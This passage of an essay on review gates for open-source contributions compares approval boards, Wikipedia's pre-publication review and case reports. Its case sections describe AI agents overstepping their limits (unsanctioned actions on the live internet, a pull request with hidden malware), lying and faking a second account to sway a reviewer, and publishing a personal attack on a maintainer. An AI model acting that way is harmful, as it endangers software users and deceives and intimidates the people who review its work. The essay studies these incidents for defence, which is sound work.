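### Approval boards in companies

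Long before coding agents, many companies added a heavier form of friction by requiring a change approval board, a group outside the development team, to approve changes before release. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed several years of surveys by DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google. Teams that needed outside approval released changes less often and took longer to deliver them and to recover from failures. Their share of failed changes was no lower.

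DORA's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Organisations that required it were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because DORA's definition of performance includes speed, and waiting for a board's approval slows a team almost by definition.

The failure rates matter more here, but they come from respondents' own reports. Companies may also introduce boards because they have had serious failures or because their systems are riskier, which could hide a benefit. Even so, if boards prevented a large share of failures, the survey would probably have shown some sign of it, and it didn't. One plausible reason is that board members often know less about a change than the people who wrote it. Delay can also lead teams to combine many changes into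 one large release, which is harder to check.

These results are evidence against adding a distant approver to a gate, but they provide little evidence about caps. This is because a board reviews changes by the company's own employees, whose output the company wants, while an open-source project uses a cap to reduce submissions from strangers.

### Review before publication on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a closer comparison because strangers can edit it and volunteers check their work. On most editions, an edit appears immediately and other editors can undo it later. Some editions use an extension called FlaggedRevs, which holds edits by new or unregistered users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. Registered editors can earn an exemption, which on German Wikipedia requires at least 300 edits, including at least 30 with a comment.

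*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 language editions for a year before and a year after each introduced the system. It counted an edit as bad if another editor later reverted it. The table shows the immediate change in each monthly measure, in standard deviations of that edition's own monthly figures. A change of −1 is large compared with ordinary month-to-month variation.

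| Monthly measure | Editors without accounts | First-time registered editors | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All reverted edits | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits reverted | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Total edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The system clearly kept bad edits out of public view. This follows almost directly from its design, since edits that volunteers reject before publication never appear. The study doesn't measure how many bad edits volunteers approved and nobody ever reverted.

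Editors without accounts made fewer edits, but the share that other editors reverted barely changed. The delay seems to have discouraged good and bad edits about equally. Tran and colleagues say the fall in total edits was not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but its p-value of 0.003 is below their stated threshold of 0.00625.

The other results are mostly close to zero, but they don't rule out moderate effects. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. Only slightly fewer newcomers came back to edit again. Among registered newcomers, the estimated loss was mostly among those whose first edit was never published, and the effect was close to zero for those whose first edit was published.

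The median wait for edits by people without accounts was two hours on German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 people who could approve edits, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422. An average across editions could therefore hide serious losses where reviewers were slow. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, stopped enabling the system on new editions because of technical problems and the staff time it required.

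The editions introduced the system before today's AI agents existed, so the study can't show how well the system works on their edits. Keeping the wait to two hours requires enough volunteers to review edits as they arrive. If agents multiplied the number of edits, the German edition could end up with delays like the Russian one's, and its newcomers might react differently.

### Approving the bot instead of each edit

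Wikipedia bots do repetitive work, such as fixing links, too fast for any volunteer to check each edit. Under English Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator first describes the task and how fast the bot will work. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group usually allow a short trial, often of around 50 edits, and examine the results. If they approve the task, the bot may do it without approval for each edit, but a new task needs a new request. The bot has its own labelled account, unlike the agents at Bashi AI, so editors can tell which changes it made and administrators can block it.

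A trial saves reviewers a great deal of attention when the bot behaves predictably. If a simple script makes a mistake, it will probably repeat it during the trial, so someone is likely to spot it. A trial is weaker evidence about an AI agent that writes different text each time. If volunteers find no errors in 50 independent edits, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. At that rate, 10,000 later edits would contain about 600 errors. An agent's developer can also replace the underlying model after approval, and then the trial results no longer describe the system making the edits.

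In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned using language models to write or rewrite article text, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation. That month they also blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been editing without bot approval. An agent with a narrow task can still seek approval, but approval doesn't exempt it from the rule on article text.

Both rules depend on people noticing violations, because English Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately. An operator can avoid the trial by running an agent through an ordinary account, at least until another editor becomes suspicious. Bot approval therefore works best with operators who are willing to identify themselves.

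### Lost contributions and saved attention

Figures from Afroz and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect of refusing pull requests from strangers. In the 294 repositories, people who submitted only once opened about 450 of roughly 8,200 pull requests a week in 2025. Refusing those 450 would have cut the number of pull requests by about 5%, but projects would have lost about 180 changes a week that they thought worth merging. Even if pull requests from one-time contributors took twice as long to review as others, refusing them would have saved only about 10% of reviewers' time.

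The real loss would be larger, because a project can't tell in advance who will submit only once, so it would also turn away the first attempt of everyone who would have come back. But a project like DataFusion, where new accounts more than tripled in a few months, could save much more time than these averages suggest.

Agents have also changed the value of a contribution. Suppose a project receives 100 outside pull requests a month, spends half an hour reviewing each and merges ten. That is five hours of review per merged change. If a maintainer could direct an agent to write the same change in an hour, including review, the project would lose little code by refusing outsiders, but it might not learn that the change was needed. Flue's approach keeps some of that knowledge, although agents can also write bug reports, which maintainers then have to sort through.

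Saving reviewers' attention also doesn't guarantee better review, because they might spend the extra time on new features instead of reading more carefully. None of these studies measured whether reviewers caught more harmful changes after a project made submitting harder. If a cap reduces the number of submissions and reviewers catch the same share of harmful changes as before, fewer harmful changes still get through, provided the cap doesn't turn away good submissions more often than bad ones.

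In the longer term, a project may run out of reviewers. Afroz and colleagues warn that closing to outsiders cuts off the supply of future maintainers, though their data end too early to show this happening. If 10% of a project's reviewers leave each year and nobody replaces them, only 59% remain after five years. Unless submissions fall just as much, each remaining reviewer will have more to read.

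## Case reports of harmful submissions

Unlike totals for thousands of pull requests, case reports can show how one harmful change got past a particular check, or why it didn't. Two of the four cases below involve people who submitted harmful code before coding agents were common, and the other two involve agents.

### Deliberately flawed patches to Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to the developers of the Linux kernel without telling them it was an experiment. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later investigated. According to its timeline, which Cook (2021) discussed on the kernel mailing list, the researchers used false identities.

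University of Minnesota researchers sent five patches to Linux kernel maintainers from two fake accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The maintainers rejected the four that contained vulnerabilities, according to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* (2021). TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that the board found no deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel.

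Four rejections are weak evidence of a reliable gate. Reviewers who miss half of all patches with planted flaws would still reject four in a row about one time in 16. A maintainer can also reject a patch for another reason without noticing the flaw.

On 20 April 2021, senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman believed that the researchers had started submitting harmful patches again. He asked developers to stop accepting the university's patches and to re-examine those already in the kernel. The Board soon judged that the university had sent the recent patches in good faith, but the second review found problems in some of those already accepted. Kroah-Hartman reverted 37 patches out of more than 150, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. A kernel developer explained in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that a patch was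 reverted only if reviewers found fault with it.

Desde Linux gives the number of re-examined commits as 435, so the two totals probably cover different sets of patches. The 37 reverts would be about 9% of the larger total and at most 25% of the smaller one. Maintainers had accepted all 37 of the reverted commits the first time. The second group of reviewers had reason to be suspicious, much like the instructed reviewers in the planted-flaw experiments, which may have helped them find more flaws. Some of the flaws may also have been minor.

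The second review took more than 80 developers but missed a visiting student. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021) reported that the student had sent four more patches from an email address the Board had not listed. Even an audit of one institution's work depends on knowing which accounts belong to it.

Outside researchers had objected to the experiment in November 2020, about three months after the first patches. The university eventually apologised, and the researchers who ran the experiment withdrew their paper. The Board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide for researchers who work with kernel developers.

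### The xz Utils backdoor

Harmful code reached users of xz Utils, a file-compression package that many Linux systems include. Two releases, one in late February 2024 and one on 9 March, contained a backdoor that could compromise remote logins, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). Andres Freund disclosed it on 29 March, about a month after the first bad release.

Freund found the xz backdoor while investigating odd symptoms on a development version of Debian, a Linux distribution, not while reviewing xz. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that over several weeks he had noticed remote logins using a lot of processor time and errors from a debugging tool. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then found that the original project was the source. If the backdoor had not slowed logins, it could have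 stayed hidden much longer.

The harmful files came from an account that could add code to the project directly, so whoever was responsible did not need to get past a maintainer. Freund, quoted in a reply by Delalande (2024), argued that the account's owner was either involved or had a badly compromised computer. He thought the second explanation less likely because the owner had discussed related "fixes" on several mailing lists. Caps and invitation rules are aimed at strangers, so they would not have stopped these files.

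Reading the code in the repository would not have been enough to catch the attack either. The attacker disguised most of the malicious code as test data and put another part only in the packages that users download, so, as Hackaday notes, nothing in the repository looked wrong. Reviewers usually assume that users will get the code they reviewed, but these packages differed from it. Building each release automatically from the reviewed code would prevent such differences, though it would not expose harmful data that reviewers had already accepted as a test file.

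The day Freund published his findings, Delalande called for extra scrutiny of recent kernel patches involving the account's owner. By the next day, GitHub had disabled the repository. This broke the links in Freund's message, so Patrakov (2024) posted replacements that pointed to a surviving copy. Several Linux distributions issued updates. According to Linux Compatible, most of the affected distributions were very new or took in new software continuously. Distributions that wait before adopting new versions had mostly not taken the bad releases yet, but the delay helped only because someone found the backdoor before it ended.

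### An agent that argued with its reviewers

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, was comparing seven models on two simulated hacking challenges. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some of the figures below are calculated by subtraction.

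| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The runs were not all independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that infecting a stranger's open-source project would help it reach its simulated target. It submitted a pull request containing hidden malware to myNetwork, a network-scanning program, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

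Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, found the pull request while looking for projects that would improve his CV. He posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation, changed the code to make it look harmless and used a second account to pose as a user who had checked it independently. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that Demir told Reuters he thought he was dealing with a person because "it was clearly lying to me". He began to doubt his conclusion, so he ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude to help examine it. Both checks supported his warning. The project's developer then closed the pull request and confirmed that it contained malware.

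AISI credits a human reviewer with catching the code. The reviewer did make the final decision, but Demir, who had no formal role in the project, raised the alarm first. Nobody knows whether the developer would have spotted the malware without him. An invitation rule might have kept out the agent, and possibly Demir too.

The second account was dangerous because an independent opinion is normally worth having. One agent controlled both accounts, so the second endorsement added no information. Required approvals offer some protection against fake accounts, but apparent agreement among users could still sway a maintainer who reads the discussion.

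Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, describes a graphic from AISI's technical report that gives a timeline of 34.5 hours for the episode. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not detect it until 28 July, when it noticed unusual network traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI concluded that good security practice, human judgement and caution about AI-written code had prevented the worst outcomes, but that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Demir's case supports this, since he found the pull request by luck and nearly talked himself out of the warning. Checking the code was also risky. According to the same graphic, an outsider tested some of the agent's malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent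 briefly had access to that environment.

The test conditions limit what the incident implies about ordinary agents. In some runs, AISI gave the agents the wrong instructions, which led them to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. Some agents with the right instructions also broke the rules, so the error doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters. AISI still does not know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

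Afterwards, AISI began restricting internet access more tightly and adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way. GitHub suspended the fake accounts. These measures make such pull requests less likely, but they don't help maintainers recognise them.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the case of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, the reviewer was harmed, but the code was not the problem. On 10 February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request for a minor speed improvement that the project had labelled a good first task, as Willison's post on the case (2026) describes. Volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it because the project required contributions to come from people, according to a press summary in the AI Incident Database.

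The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. 404 Media's *ars technica pulls article with ai fabricated quotes about ai generated article* quotes the agent accusing him of "gatekeeping" and insisting that he had not rejected the code for being wrong. The agent seems to have been right about the reason for the rejection. Shambaugh applied a rule about who may submit, so the case doesn't show whether reviewers catch faulty code.

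Shambaugh later studied the agent's activity and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break. His forensic post on The Shamblog and a later one together show that it opened the pull request and published the attack within the first eight hours. Few people could research and write a personal attack that fast while also submitting code.

How far the agent acted alone is uncertain. Its operator came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" with very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that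 a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent's personality file contained instructions not to back down and to "call things out". Nobody can verify the operator's account, and the published version of the file may be incomplete.

The agent apologised within the same 59 hours but continued submitting code to other projects. Its operator kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He has since called for ways to identify agents and trace them to the people responsible.

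Closing a pull request usually takes a maintainer a few minutes. If it can also provoke a public attack, some maintainers may accept doubtful work or stop reviewing, although one case can't show that any do. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew the author was an agent, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had time to publish a reply that day. He doubts that the next targets will be as well prepared.

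### Why cases can't show how often gates fail

A single case can prove that something is possible. The xz backdoor shows that malicious code can reach users through a release package that differs from the repository. The myNetwork case shows that people can refuse an agent's code under pressure, and that an agent can apply such pressure. These cases can help a project decide which weaknesses to fix, even if nobody knows how common the attacks are.

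Case reports, like repository records, omit harmful changes that nobody found. A reader commenting on LWN's report about the Linux affair argued that a malicious contributor who never published a paper about it would most likely have gone unnoticed. Many successful reviews are missing too, as with approval prompts, because a maintainer who closes a suspicious pull request in two minutes has little reason to write about it.

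Because so much is missing from the public record, it can look the same whether a review gate works well or badly. Suppose two groups of projects each receive 100 harmful changes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes that reviewers stop | 80 | 20 |
| Stopped changes that become public | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful changes that reviewers miss | 20 | 80 |
| Missed changes that become public | 2 | 2 |

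Each group has ten published catches and two published failures, even though reviewers in Group A stop four times as many harmful changes as those in Group B. The numbers of published catches are equal because maintainers in Group B report half of their catches, while those in Group A report one in eight.

Dramatic cases are also more likely to become public, and each can produce many reports. The AI Incident Database groups several articles and blog posts about matplotlib under one incident, so counting articles would make one event look like many. Published accounts can also be wrong. Ars Technica withdrew its article on the matplotlib case after its reporter used AI to produce quotations that Shambaugh had never said. 404 Media warned that agents were being "overhyped and misrepresented", and pointed to people posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Case reports are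 especially poor evidence about drift, because small problems that accumulate, such as repeated duplicates of a date function, are unlikely to make the news.

Unlike most case evidence, AISI's figure of 10 in 122 comes from a known number of runs. The rate, about 8%, applies only to those models, tasks and settings. It measures how often agents took unsanctioned action, not how often reviewers miss malicious code. AISI has since searched around 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it may have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such a search can reveal undetected cases, as the second review of the Minnesota patches did, but it still misses cases the searchers don't recognise.

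Planting known flaws avoids much of the problem, because the testers know what they submitted. The Minnesota researchers did this without consent, which led to a withdrawn paper, a breakdown of trust and a great deal of extra work. One LWN commenter compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own employees. Another replied that in a company someone senior authorises the test and employees have usually accepted the terms. An open-source project could do the same if its maintainers agreed in advance to occasional tests and a few of them made sure no planted flaw was merged. Reviewers who expect tests may read more carefully than usual, so the measured detection rate would apply only while the tests continued.
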